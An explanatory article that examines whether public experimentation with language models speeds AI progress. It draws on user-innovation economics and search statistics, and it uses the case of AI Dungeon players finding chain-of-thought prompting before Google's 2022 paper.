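# How public experimentation with language models affects the pace of AI innovation

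## What is public experimentation with language models, and what is it said to speed up?

Public experimentation with language models is when people who do not work for a model's developer try out, modify and build on the model. They range from casual users to hobby programmers, academics and start-ups. This is said to speed up AI progress because many people trying many things with general language models find uses and techniques that the developers did not. The counterpart to public experimentation is the work inside the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

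How much the public contributes is open to dispute. Outsiders are numerous and want many different things from a model. But the laboratory that builds a model has it first, knows how it was trained, and employs people who do little but improve it. It might have made the same discoveries a few weeks later, or already made them without announcing them.

Some public experimentation is what economists call user innovation, which is done by people who expect to benefit from using a thing rather than selling it. A teacher who works out a better way to get a model to mark essays is a user innovator. A start-up that sells an essay-marking service also takes part in public experimentation, but it is not a user innovator, or not mainly one.

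### Why one model can serve tasks nobody planned

A language model is a program that takes some text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training until the predictions are good. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text, only to predict the next word. According to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019), OpenAI found that GPT-2 could also do rudimentary translation, question answering and summarising, though it had not been trained specifically for any of them. The usual explanation is that the internet contains many questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a program has to learn something about how people answer and summarise to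 predict such text well.

In June 2020, OpenAI began to offer access to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. BloombergQuint explained that month that companies and researchers had typically tuned an AI system to one limited task. The new product instead took in any text, called a prompt, and returned text, so a user could set the model a different task by writing a different prompt. OpenAI (2020) compared this to programming and said the model would try to continue the pattern when shown a few examples of what the user wanted, with success that varied with the difficulty of the task.

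If anyone can set a new task by writing a new sentence, then nobody, including the developer, has a full list of what the model can do. OpenAI invited outsiders to help explore the model's strengths and limits. It also gave the difficulty of foreseeing uses as one reason to keep the model on its own computers, where it could cut off access.

The capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people have so far got them to do. Elicitation is the effort to close that gap by bringing out the best performance a model is capable of. As a small example, OpenAI (2022) warned in its launch notice for ChatGPT that the model might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. OpenAI added that results could also change when a user tried the same prompt again. This makes users' reports harder to trust, because someone who tries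 ten phrasings and publishes the one that worked may have found a better prompt or may just have been lucky.

### What outsiders do with a model

They prompt it, they combine it with other models and tools, and they integrate it into existing systems.

Prompting takes no equipment and no skill beyond writing. A user can prompt a model to produce a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before its answer.

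Combining a language model with other tools takes some programming. On its own, a model produces text and stops. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that can run the model repeatedly, pass its output to a search engine or a calculator, store notes for later, and check the result. A model that uses a scaffold to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction is an agent.

Integration means putting a model into an existing product or routine. When OpenAI let developers connect to the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023, early adopters included the messaging service Snapchat, the study site Quizlet, the grocery service Instacart and the shopping platform Shopify, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*. Companies mostly learn from integration where a model is useful, and only sometimes how to make it perform better.

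Fewer people change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. This requires either a copy of the model's weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did from the start with GPT-3. Researchers group fine-tuning with prompting methods, tools and scaffolds as "post-training enhancements", which are techniques applied after a model's main training to improve its performance.

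### How access widened

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. Outsiders began working with GPT-2 before the full release. In May the programmer Adam King opened TalkToTransformer, a website where anyone could type to the newly released models, and in July DeepTabNine built a tool on GPT-2 that completed lines of computer code. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

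OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. It kept GPT-3's weights to itself, but from June 2020 approved customers could send the model text over the internet and receive text back. By September, tens of thousands of people had applied to the academic access programme, which was starting with a very limited number of researchers.

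Many people first experimented with language models through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a model wrote the story in reply to whatever the player typed. Its creator, Nick Walton, had built the first version at a student hackathon. In July 2020, AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade* announced a version based on GPT-3 for premium players, after several weeks of work with OpenAI that included fine-tuning on the game's data. It cost $10 a month (Publishers Weekly, 2020). Players soon used the game to try out GPT-3 in general, and some observers credit them with early prompting techniques. Walton (2020) thought the game was a poor test of GPT-3. To stop people from using it to access OpenAI's interface, the game produced its first reply to any custom prompt with GPT-2, and later replies came from a model fine-tuned and adjusted for storytelling. Players' reports from that summer are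 therefore good evidence of what people tried, but weaker evidence of what GPT-3 could do.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It removed most of the remaining barriers to public experimentation because it was free and conversational. OpenAI asked for users' feedback and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports. The model was only partly new, since OpenAI had fine-tuned it from a series that finished training in early 2022.

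Access to language models next widened through a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. On 3 March someone posted the files for download on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People could then work on the weights of a recent model without asking permission. Almost anyone could talk to ChatGPT, but its users couldn't alter its weights. The leak made that possible with LLaMA, though far fewer people knew how to do it.

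Agents that anyone can install came later. In November 2025 the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published a weekend project now named OpenClaw. Users could text it from a messaging app, and it would manage a calendar, sort email, run scripts and browse the web. According to O'Reilly, Steinberger had joined OpenAI by mid-February 2026. At about that time the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 600 contributors and 10,000 changes to OpenClaw's code, less than three months after the first change. OpenAI launched its own agent, Dots, in September 2026.

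### How large the public is

The best available measure is OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users. It was 100 million in November 2023 and had doubled by August 2024, as Willison (2024) noted. OpenAI (2025) put it at more than 800 million by October 2025. It passed 1 billion in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. It was still 1.2 billion in December, when ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). All these numbers come from OpenAI itself.

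Most of these people are not experimenting in any strong sense. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT, said in autumn 2026 that early users had come mainly for help with writing and code, and that over the past year they had moved towards looking up people, places, products, and answers to questions about health and money. Users are unlikely to discover new techniques through such lookups.

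Far fewer people build things with language models than chat with them. In October 2025 OpenAI counted 4 million developers who had built with its models at some point, or about one for every 200 weekly users of ChatGPT. In 2026 it reported just over 2 million weekly users of Codex, its programming tool, and more than 900 million of ChatGPT. Even so, 4 million is many times the combined research staff of all the frontier laboratories.

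Use through software has also grown faster than use through conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers' programs had exchanged 200 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute with OpenAI's models in 2023 and now exchanged 6 billion (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). By 2026 the rate was above 15 billion, more than 75 times the 2023 rate, while ChatGPT's weekly users had risen about ninefold over the same period. A finished product with many customers generates tokens all day without anyone trying anything new, so the rise in tokens does not mean that experimentation grew as much.

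These counts also err in the other direction because they omit everyone who uses another company's models or runs an open-weight model on a private machine, where much of the modifying happens.

### Three meanings of "faster"

The public speeds up AI progress only if progress is faster than it would have been had the laboratories worked alone. If an outsider publishes a technique in March that a laboratory would have found in June, the public has contributed only three months' use of it. This comparison applies to any kind of progress, but people have at least three kinds in mind, and evidence that the public speeds up one is often poor evidence that it speeds up another.

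**More performance from an existing model.** Someone finds a prompt, tool, scaffold or fine-tuning method that helps a model already in use do better. This is the easiest kind to test, because researchers can compare the same model's scores on the same tasks with and without the enhancement. To compare different enhancements, they use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does. A gain of 5 means that, without the enhancement, the model would have needed five times the training compute to reach the same score on those tasks. The same technique may not help on other tasks. Such a test measures the size of an improvement, but it doesn't show who found it or how soon someone else would have.

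**Better new models** are said to come sooner when the public's discoveries, data, complaints or money go into the next model a laboratory trains. Comparing scores does little to test this, because successive models differ in compute, data and the staff's own ideas all at once. Testing it takes historical evidence that traces an outsider's discovery to a laboratory's training methods, along with some judgement about what the laboratory already knew. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it was eager to collect feedback for its work on improving the system. This shows that OpenAI had a way to collect feedback and intended to use it, but not how much of that feedback reached later models.

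Public experimentation is said to speed up the discovery of **useful applications in the economy**, which can happen without any change to the model itself. The relevant evidence is who uses the model, for what, and what they save or earn compared with similar people who don't use it. Much of the process is diffusion, the spread of a technique or capability from its first holders to others. In *Power to the people*, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues that language models have spread in an unusual direction. Electricity, computers and the internet went from governments and large organisations to individuals, whereas language models benefited individuals first. He thinks this happened because a model offers passable skill in a great many fields, which lets one person do things that were out of reach before, such as writing an app or making sense of a legal document.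 A company that already employs programmers and lawyers only gets a bit better at what it does.

If Karpathy is right, statistics on firms will miss much of the benefit. But he wrote when ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and companies have since become much bigger customers. By 2026 they supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI expected their share to match that of consumers by the end of the year. However, revenue doesn't measure how much companies benefit from the models.

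## Why might many users find what a laboratory misses?

The developers who have built with OpenAI's models far outnumber its research staff, but that alone doesn't mean they will find things the staff miss. Economists and management scholars have proposed four reasons why they might. Users know things about their own work that a producer doesn't, they make far more attempts, they can try more combinations of existing tools, and their work and the producer's can each make the other more valuable. Most of this theory comes from studies of machinery, sports equipment and software, and parts of it fit language models better than others.

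### Knowledge that is costly to move

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to mark school essays well. An experienced teacher can tell a pupil's own idea from a phrase memorised for the exam, but she might struggle to write down how she does it. To use her knowledge, the laboratory would have to interview her, watch her mark and probably misunderstand her a few times. If she experiments with the model herself, she only has to type a prompt, read the marks it gives and change the prompt until they look right.

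Knowledge like hers is "sticky", a term that Eric von Hippel introduced in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994). Von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, defined the stickiness of information as the extra cost of moving it to a given place in a form that a given person can use. The cost can be high because people can't state what they know, because nobody can tell in advance which details will matter, or because the recipient lacks the background to use the information. Von Hippel cites a study by David Teece of 26 projects that transferred technology between countries. Moving the know-how accounted for 19% of project costs on average, and as much as 59%.

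When information is sticky, meaning hard to transfer, people tend to solve problems where the information already is. Software producers can therefore give users tools to solve their own problems, and a model that takes instructions in plain English is an extreme example of such a tool. But the laboratory has sticky information too, such as what went into the training data and which methods failed. So users will probably lead in finding applications and prompts for particular jobs, and the laboratory in improving the model's general ability.

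Other industries show a similar split. *Horizontal innovation networks* (von Hippel, 2007) collects studies of who first developed commercially important products. Users had developed all four first-of-their-kind scientific instruments in one study and 82% of 44 major improvements to such instruments, but none of the six engineering plastics in another study. Von Hippel attributes the difference to plastics makers already knowing what their customers wanted, such as cheaper and stronger materials. Answering mathematics problems is more like making plastics than like marking essays, because an AI laboratory already knows that right answers are better and can count them.

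Most user innovation comes from what von Hippel calls lead users, who face a need months or years before most of the market does and expect to gain a lot from meeting it. This gives them a head start over producers, who may not yet know that the need exists or how many customers will share it.

Von Hippel also set out three conditions under which users can develop and spread innovations among themselves without a manufacturer. Some users must gain enough from innovating to do it, some must have a reason to give away what they found, and users must be able to reproduce the innovation about as cheaply as a company could.

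Language models meet the first condition, since a prompt takes a minute to try and the person who writes it gets the better answer. In eight surveys von Hippel gathered, between 10% and nearly 40% of users had developed something for their own use. Many respondents were experts or enthusiasts, so the share among ChatGPT's users is probably much lower. But even one in a thousand of its 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.2 million people.

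The second condition holds for only some users. The teacher loses nothing if another school copies her prompt, and she may gain some reputation. A start-up that sells essay marking has good reason to keep its prompts secret, but such secrets tend to get out. In a study of 100 American firms, cited by von Hippel, Edwin Mansfield found that details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. But if a laboratory would have made the same discovery within that year, the start-up has sped up only its own work.

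The third condition is the easiest to meet because people can copy prompts for free. Scaffolds are code and modified models are files, so people can share both through forums such as r/LocalLLaMA on Reddit. Nearly all of these users depend on a company for the underlying model, but von Hippel's theory allows for this. Early acrobatic kayakers bought glass matting and liquid plastic from manufacturers, then designed and built the new boats themselves.

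### More attempts

Many users might also find techniques that a few experts miss simply because they make more attempts, even if none of them has special knowledge. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a useful technique, such as a phrase that gets a model to write out a chain of thought. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N, which is about 2% for 2,000 attempts and almost 100% for a million.

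Most attempts vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. If their quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), one can calculate how good the best one will be on average.

| Independent attempts | Chance of finding the 1-in-100,000 technique | Expected best attempt, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 3.4 |
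| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 4.9 |

The returns to more attempts diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million improves the expected best by only about 1.6 standard deviations. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives a more general rule. After K independent attempts, the next one has about a 1/K chance of beating the best so far, whatever distribution the attempts come from.

How much extra attempts improve the best outcome depends on how outcomes are distributed. Under an exponential distribution, where extremely good outcomes are very rare, the best outcome grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 2,000 attempts to a million less than doubles it. Under a Pareto distribution, extremely good outcomes are more common. If its exponent is 2, the best outcome grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so the same increase makes it about 22 times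 as good. The case for having many users experiment is therefore much stronger if most techniques are nearly worthless and a few are worth a great deal.

These figures apply when people try different things, but many users read the same guides and copy the same popular prompts. If the quality of any two attempts has a correlation of 0.5, the best of a million attempts is expected to be about as good as the best of 2,000 independent ones. Half of the variance is then common to all attempts, and making more attempts doesn't improve that part. The rest varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1, which lowers the expected best from 4.9 to 3.4.

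The figures also assume that a user's attempt is as good on average as a researcher's. If researchers' attempts are better by 1.4 standard deviations, the best of 2,000 of theirs matches the best of a million from the public. That is a big advantage, but people who trained the model could have it. But researchers' attempts are probably correlated too, since people who work together tend to think alike.

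Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used real contests to test the value of extra searchers. TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions, split the entrants to each contest into "rooms" of at most 20 people. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed mainly against the others in their room. Nearly all rooms had at least 15 competitors, and the number varied largely by accident, because some people signed up and didn't appear. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, using 9,661 observations on 645 problems and adjusting for the competitors' skill ratings.

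Each added competitor lowered the average score by about 5 points, from a mean of 283, probably because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The greater chance of someone finding a very good solution roughly offset the loss of effort.

The effect of adding competitors depended on the kind of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry or sorting, and had a standard approach. On these, each added competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. Other problems mixed several fields. One of them, about the odds of scoring in a basketball game, needed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. On mixed problems, each added competitor raised the best score by about 2 points. This gain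 is small and imprecisely estimated, but the difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant.

For language models, this suggests that extra users help most when nobody knows the right approach, as with a new kind of model or tool. It may also help that users come from many fields. In a study cited by Boudreau and colleagues, Jeppesen and Lakhani found that people on InnoCentive, a site where companies post research problems, were more likely to solve a problem the further it was from their own expertise. Competition should discourage language model users less than it did TopCoder's programmers, because most users aren't trying to win anything. But the contests mostly show the effect of expanding a group from 15 people to 20, which is weak evidence about expanding one from 2,000 to a million. TopCoder also ran every solution through a large set of automatic tests,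 so nobody could overlook a good one.

### Combining existing parts

Many things people build with language models, especially scaffolds, combine existing parts. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Twenty parts can form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), while 200 parts can form 19,900. If a combination can include any number of parts, 20 parts allow more than a million combinations.

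Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth on this idea and compared invention to plant breeders crossing existing varieties. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones. Most of the potential ideas may be bad. Jones repeats a story that when Paul Romer presented the arithmetic of combinations at a seminar, George Akerlof asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream.

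Combinations seem to matter in practice. Jones cites a study of US patents by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, in which the share based on new combinations of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades.

Recombination can also offset the diminishing returns to more attempts. If each new part doubles the number of possible combinations, and the best outcome grows with the logarithm of the number people have tried, each new part improves the best outcome by about the same amount. But this holds only if people try all the combinations.

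If testing is what limits progress, it helps to have many people testing things for their own reasons. A team that evaluates 20 pairs a week would need about 19 years to get through 19,900 of them. Ten thousand people who each tried two could do it in a week if they didn't repeat each other's work. This comparison overstates the public's advantage, since a good team would skip the implausible pairs and start with the most promising ones. A laboratory can also test thousands of pairs automatically when a computer can score the results. The public adds most when judging a result takes a person who has a real use for it.

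### When each side's work makes the other's more valuable

Users can speed up progress even if they find nothing that a laboratory would have missed. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg studied technologies that many industries adapt to their own needs, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor. They argued that improving such a technology makes it more worthwhile to develop applications, and that new applications make it more worthwhile to improve the technology. For example, a start-up might use a model that can read long documents to build a tool for lawyers, and what the lawyers pay makes it worthwhile to train a model that reads longer ones. The users' side of this work is often called co-invention. Because neither side collects the whole benefit of its own investment, each tends to invest less than would be best for both.

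Producers and users may also need each other's knowledge to solve a single problem. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied how engineers diagnosed 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. The engineers could observe the fault in the factory, but the specialist equipment was in the development laboratory, two to three hours away by car. The work moved between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. Apparently this was easier than moving all the relevant knowledge to one place.

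Co-invention makes it hard to say how much of the progress is due to the public. If a laboratory's new model and a user's new application are worth $10 million together and nothing apart, removing either the laboratory or the public would eliminate the whole $10 million. An estimate of what would be lost without the public therefore doesn't measure the public's share of the credit.

### Most attempts leave no trace

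The main objection is that most chatbot users keep no records, make no careful comparisons and try things that thousands of others have already tried. A million such attempts might be worth less than a few hundred careful experiments.

Unrecorded failures do little harm, except that other people may repeat them. In the example of the 1-in-100,000 technique, a million attempts should succeed about ten times, and the technique can spread even if everyone forgets the other 999,990. But at least one successful user has to notice the success and tell others. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so, the chance that the technique becomes known is about 63%. If each has a 1 in 500 chance, it is only 2%, the same as for 2,000 attempts that somebody records and evaluates properly.

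People often keep successes to themselves even when they have no reason for secrecy. Von Hippel cites a study of Australian libraries that had modified their computer catalogues. The libraries did not compete, but they had shared only 22 of 39 modifications. They said they had no convenient place to share the others, or had assumed nobody would be interested. Online forums largely solve the problem of where to share, but people may still assume that nobody would be interested.

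Some users will announce successes that were only luck. Suppose a million attempts include ten real discoveries, and 1% of the attempts look like successes by chance. The real discoveries are then hidden among about 10,000 false ones. If real discoveries always pass a retest and false ones again have a 1% chance of passing, about 100 false claims survive the first round of retesting and one survives the second. So as long as other people retest every claim, they can remove almost all the false ones with a little over 10,000 further attempts, about 1% of the original search.

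A small group may be enough to sort through what many users find. The web server software Apache began with an earlier program, whose users had written fixes for their own websites. After that program's developer left in 1994, eight of these users collected the fixes and released them together. Apache later ran about 70% of the world's websites, according to von Hippel.

Sharing prompts lets people build on each other's work, but it also leads them to explore less widely. Once a prompt becomes popular, many people start from it, and their later attempts become more alike.

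Some discoveries are also easier to verify by retesting than others. Anyone with an answer key can check whether a prompt helps a model solve more arithmetic problems. Only another teacher can check whether a prompt helps it mark essays well, and a teacher with different pupils may disagree. Users' discoveries may therefore be hardest to verify in the fields where local knowledge gives users the biggest advantage over the laboratory.

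## What have users discovered through prompting alone?

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon and other early users of GPT-3 found that the model did much better at arithmetic if it wrote out its steps. A year and a half later, Google researchers published the paper that made this technique famous as "chain of thought". AI companies now train their most capable models to write out steps without being prompted to. This has become the most important discovery that users made through prompting alone, which makes it a good test of whether such discoveries speed up AI.

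### How players got GPT-3 to do arithmetic

OpenAI's own tests had shown that GPT-3 was bad at multiplication. According to *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021), players found that it failed most simple multiplication problems when they asked for the answer directly, but could solve them if the player set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, described the discovery on his own page about GPT-3.

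Some of the original evidence survives. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists 2020 threads from the forum 4chan in which players put problems to Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese fantasy series, and Lilly, a character from a romance game. It also lists two tweets posted on 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes kleptid's experiments, in which dialogues in AI Dungeon led GPT-3 to break mathematics problems into steps and to follow procedures such as trying every possible answer. Some later retellings get the date wrong. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* puts the players' discovery in 2022 and Google's paper in 2024, both two years too late.

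An April 2026 article by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic brought the story to a wider audience. According to Lara Translate's summary of the article, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, one 4chan poster reasoned that people would need to talk to a model based on human language as they would to a person.

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a model that has only been through its first stage of training has no default personality, and continues a text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it. It is likely to follow a sum with just the answer, but is more likely to give an explanation if the text is a conversation with someone who explains things carefully.

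In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Zachary Robertson (2020) describes using AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add a list of numbers recursively, by taking the first number off the list, adding it to a running total and repeating the process with the rest. GPT-3 explained the first step badly but recovered when he prompted it further. He then used two separate copies of GPT-3, one to pick out the first number and the other to keep the total. The second copy struggled with large additions, and in a full run he had to ask for a new answer twice. He said he had almost quit several times before he found the right prompts.

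A reader who pasted in a similar opening question got a confused reply, possibly because AI Dungeon's first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2. Robertson thought the reader had given up too soon. Another reader worried that the conversations people shared most would be those in which a human's large contribution wasn't obvious. This is partly true of Robertson's own example, since he suggested recursion and coordinated the two copies himself. Later researchers mostly removed this doubt by using the same prompt for every problem.

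### Why writing out the steps helps

Suppose a model has to multiply 34 by 27. One method takes five steps: 34 × 20 = 680, 30 × 7 = 210, 4 × 7 = 28, 210 + 28 = 238, and 680 + 238 = 918. A mistake in any step makes the final answer wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability P, and mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability P^n. Gwern uses this as a simplified explanation of why the technique works.

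| Steps in the problem | Chance of a right answer at 90% per step | Chance of a right answer at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

A modest improvement on each step therefore makes a large difference to long problems. Writing out the steps provides that improvement because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. A model that answers at once has to fit all five steps into very little calculation, but if it writes "680" first, it can read that number back later and do one easy sum at a time. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement without written steps might take a model more than ten times as large.

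The formula also suggests why small models gain little. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve only 3% of five-step problems. Gwern thought the technique worked only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so AI Dungeon's players could hardly have found it before the game adopted GPT-3 in July 2020, and they found it within weeks of the change.

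GPT-3 could already write out its working, but it usually didn't unless prompted. Gwern suggests that this is because people rarely show their working in the texts it learned to imitate. A model that predicts ordinary text will therefore usually go straight to an answer, even when writing out its working first would make it more accurate.

The formula is too pessimistic for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes, as many newer models do. Writing out steps improves accuracy, but the steps don't necessarily show how the model reached its answer, as Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026).

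### From forum posts to reasoning models

Reynolds and McDonell made an early attempt to turn users' experience with prompts into research. They noted that people had mostly shared successful techniques on blogs and social media, and they credited both Robertson and kleptid with getting GPT-3 to work in steps.

Reynolds and McDonell's main experiment tested whether a better description of a task could work as well as solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 did much better with a few such examples, and many people took this to mean that the model was learning the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that the examples mostly indicated which task to do. They had two smaller versions of GPT-3 translate French into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

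| Prompt, on the larger of the two models | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Introduction of a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

Two labels raised the score more than ten examples in OpenAI's format did. With the labels in place, adding ten examples made almost no difference, and adding a single example made the translations worse, apparently because the model treated it as part of a continuing story. But this was only one task, and OpenAI had published a score of 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, higher than any of these. The experiment shows that OpenAI had underestimated what its model could do without examples, but it doesn't show that examples are useless.

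Other researchers had used training to get models to write out their steps. Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, trained a model to explain its answers to algebra problems, three years before anyone could play AI Dungeon with GPT-3. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on written solutions to school mathematics problems, and published the problems as a test called GSM8K. Later that year Nye and colleagues, in *Show Your Work*, taught models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", which helped them do long addition and predict what a computer program would do. The players, by contrast, found that a general model could work in steps without being trained to, if it was prompted properly.

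*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues at Google, January 2022) established this with proper tests. Putting a few worked examples before each question raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's largest model, from 18% to 57% on GSM8K. Small models didn't benefit, which matched what Gwern had observed.

In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that even the examples were unnecessary. They only added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question. The accuracy of one version of GPT-3 rose from 10% to 41% on GSM8K, and from 18% to 79% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Both papers tested the same model with and without the technique, so the gains come from the prompt alone.

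Developers then began to train models to write the steps without a special prompt. In a method called STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes out steps for many problems, and researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeat the process with the improved model. According to Gwern, training models on step-by-step text was standard by 2023.

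In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, widely seen as the first "reasoning model". Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) places o1 at the end of a four-year line of work on having models write out their steps, though many users thought that models had learned to reason overnight. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. GPT-4o already wrote out its working on most mathematics problems, so much of the gain must have come from the new training, which no user could have done with a prompt.

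### Did the players speed anything up?

The players were early, but later researchers may not have learned anything from them. Only one documented path connects the players to a famous result. Reynolds and McDonell, who had credited the players, proposed the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". Kojima and colleagues cited them for it and compared it with other phrasings. It reached 72% on MultiArith, while Kojima and colleagues' own prompt reached 79%.

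But that path leads only to the version without examples. Wei and colleagues had published the version with examples four months earlier, and presented it as following from the work of Ling, Cobbe and others who had trained models on written solutions. Gwern himself says that academic groups repeatedly "rediscovered" the technique. If the players had never posted anything, the version with examples would probably have appeared at about the same time, and someone would soon have tried it without examples.

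People disagree about how much the delay between players finding the technique and papers describing it affected the pace of AI progress. One view is that progress slowed because only a small circle knew of the technique for a year or more. Many groups began using it and training models on it once it became widely known, so wider publicity in 2020 would have brought those gains forward. More capable models would also have attracted customers and investors earlier, and the effects of that investment would have built up over time.

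The opposing view is that the players did not matter because the idea is obvious. Anyone who wants a model to solve mathematics problems will think of asking it to show its working, and people inside the laboratories had reportedly discussed this many times. On this view, the idea became popular in 2022 because models had become good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on progress. Some people who held this view also doubted that training on written steps had contributed much to products such as ChatGPT. That doubt was reasonable before o1, but reasoning models have since made it hard to argue that such training is unimportant.

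The players' posts were public, and Robertson even gave a talk about GPT-3. The slides, *GPT3* (2020), include "Chaining ~ Break questions up" in a list of prompting methods and end with a live session in AI Dungeon. Secrecy therefore can't have been the main obstacle. The more likely obstacle was that the evidence consisted of screenshots, game transcripts and blog posts. A researcher who came across them couldn't easily tell whether the technique worked in general or whether a patient player had picked the best of many attempts, until Wei and colleagues supplied measurements.

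The players were about 18 months ahead of Wei and colleagues, so a laboratory that recognised the value of their posts at once could have advanced chain of thought by roughly that much at most. The actual gain was probably much smaller, because there is little sign that a laboratory used the posts during that time. The posts may have brought forward the version without examples by a few months, through Reynolds and McDonell's work. Chain of thought is an impressive example of many users quickly finding what a laboratory's tests had missed, but a weak example of users speeding up AI.

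Anyone who tested GPT-3's arithmetic in the usual way in June 2020 would have underestimated its ability, and people running safety tests can make the same mistake.

### The helpful AI character

AI Dungeon also let players write their own opening scenes, and some wrote scenes in which they could talk to an AI character. One player later recalled that a popular scene began by describing a conversation between a human and an advanced AI that was friendly and very helpful. An opening like this makes a model that continues stories behave somewhat like ChatGPT, because when the human in the scene asks a question, the likely continuation is a helpful answer.

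Some people see this as the origin of modern chatbots. The dates are plausible but not very precise. The player recalled writing such a scene in summer 2020 and said the game had offered the feature since December 2019. Simonite (2021), in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, confirms that AI Dungeon launched in December 2019. So players could have written an assistant scene for GPT-2 at the end of 2019, and for GPT-3 from about July 2020. But the evidence that they did is a recollection, whereas dated posts from the time survive for chain of thought.

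In December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic published a similar method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell and colleagues placed 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the user's message, so that the model would continue in the same manner. They then trained the model to behave as if those conversations were always there, which made the long prompt unnecessary.

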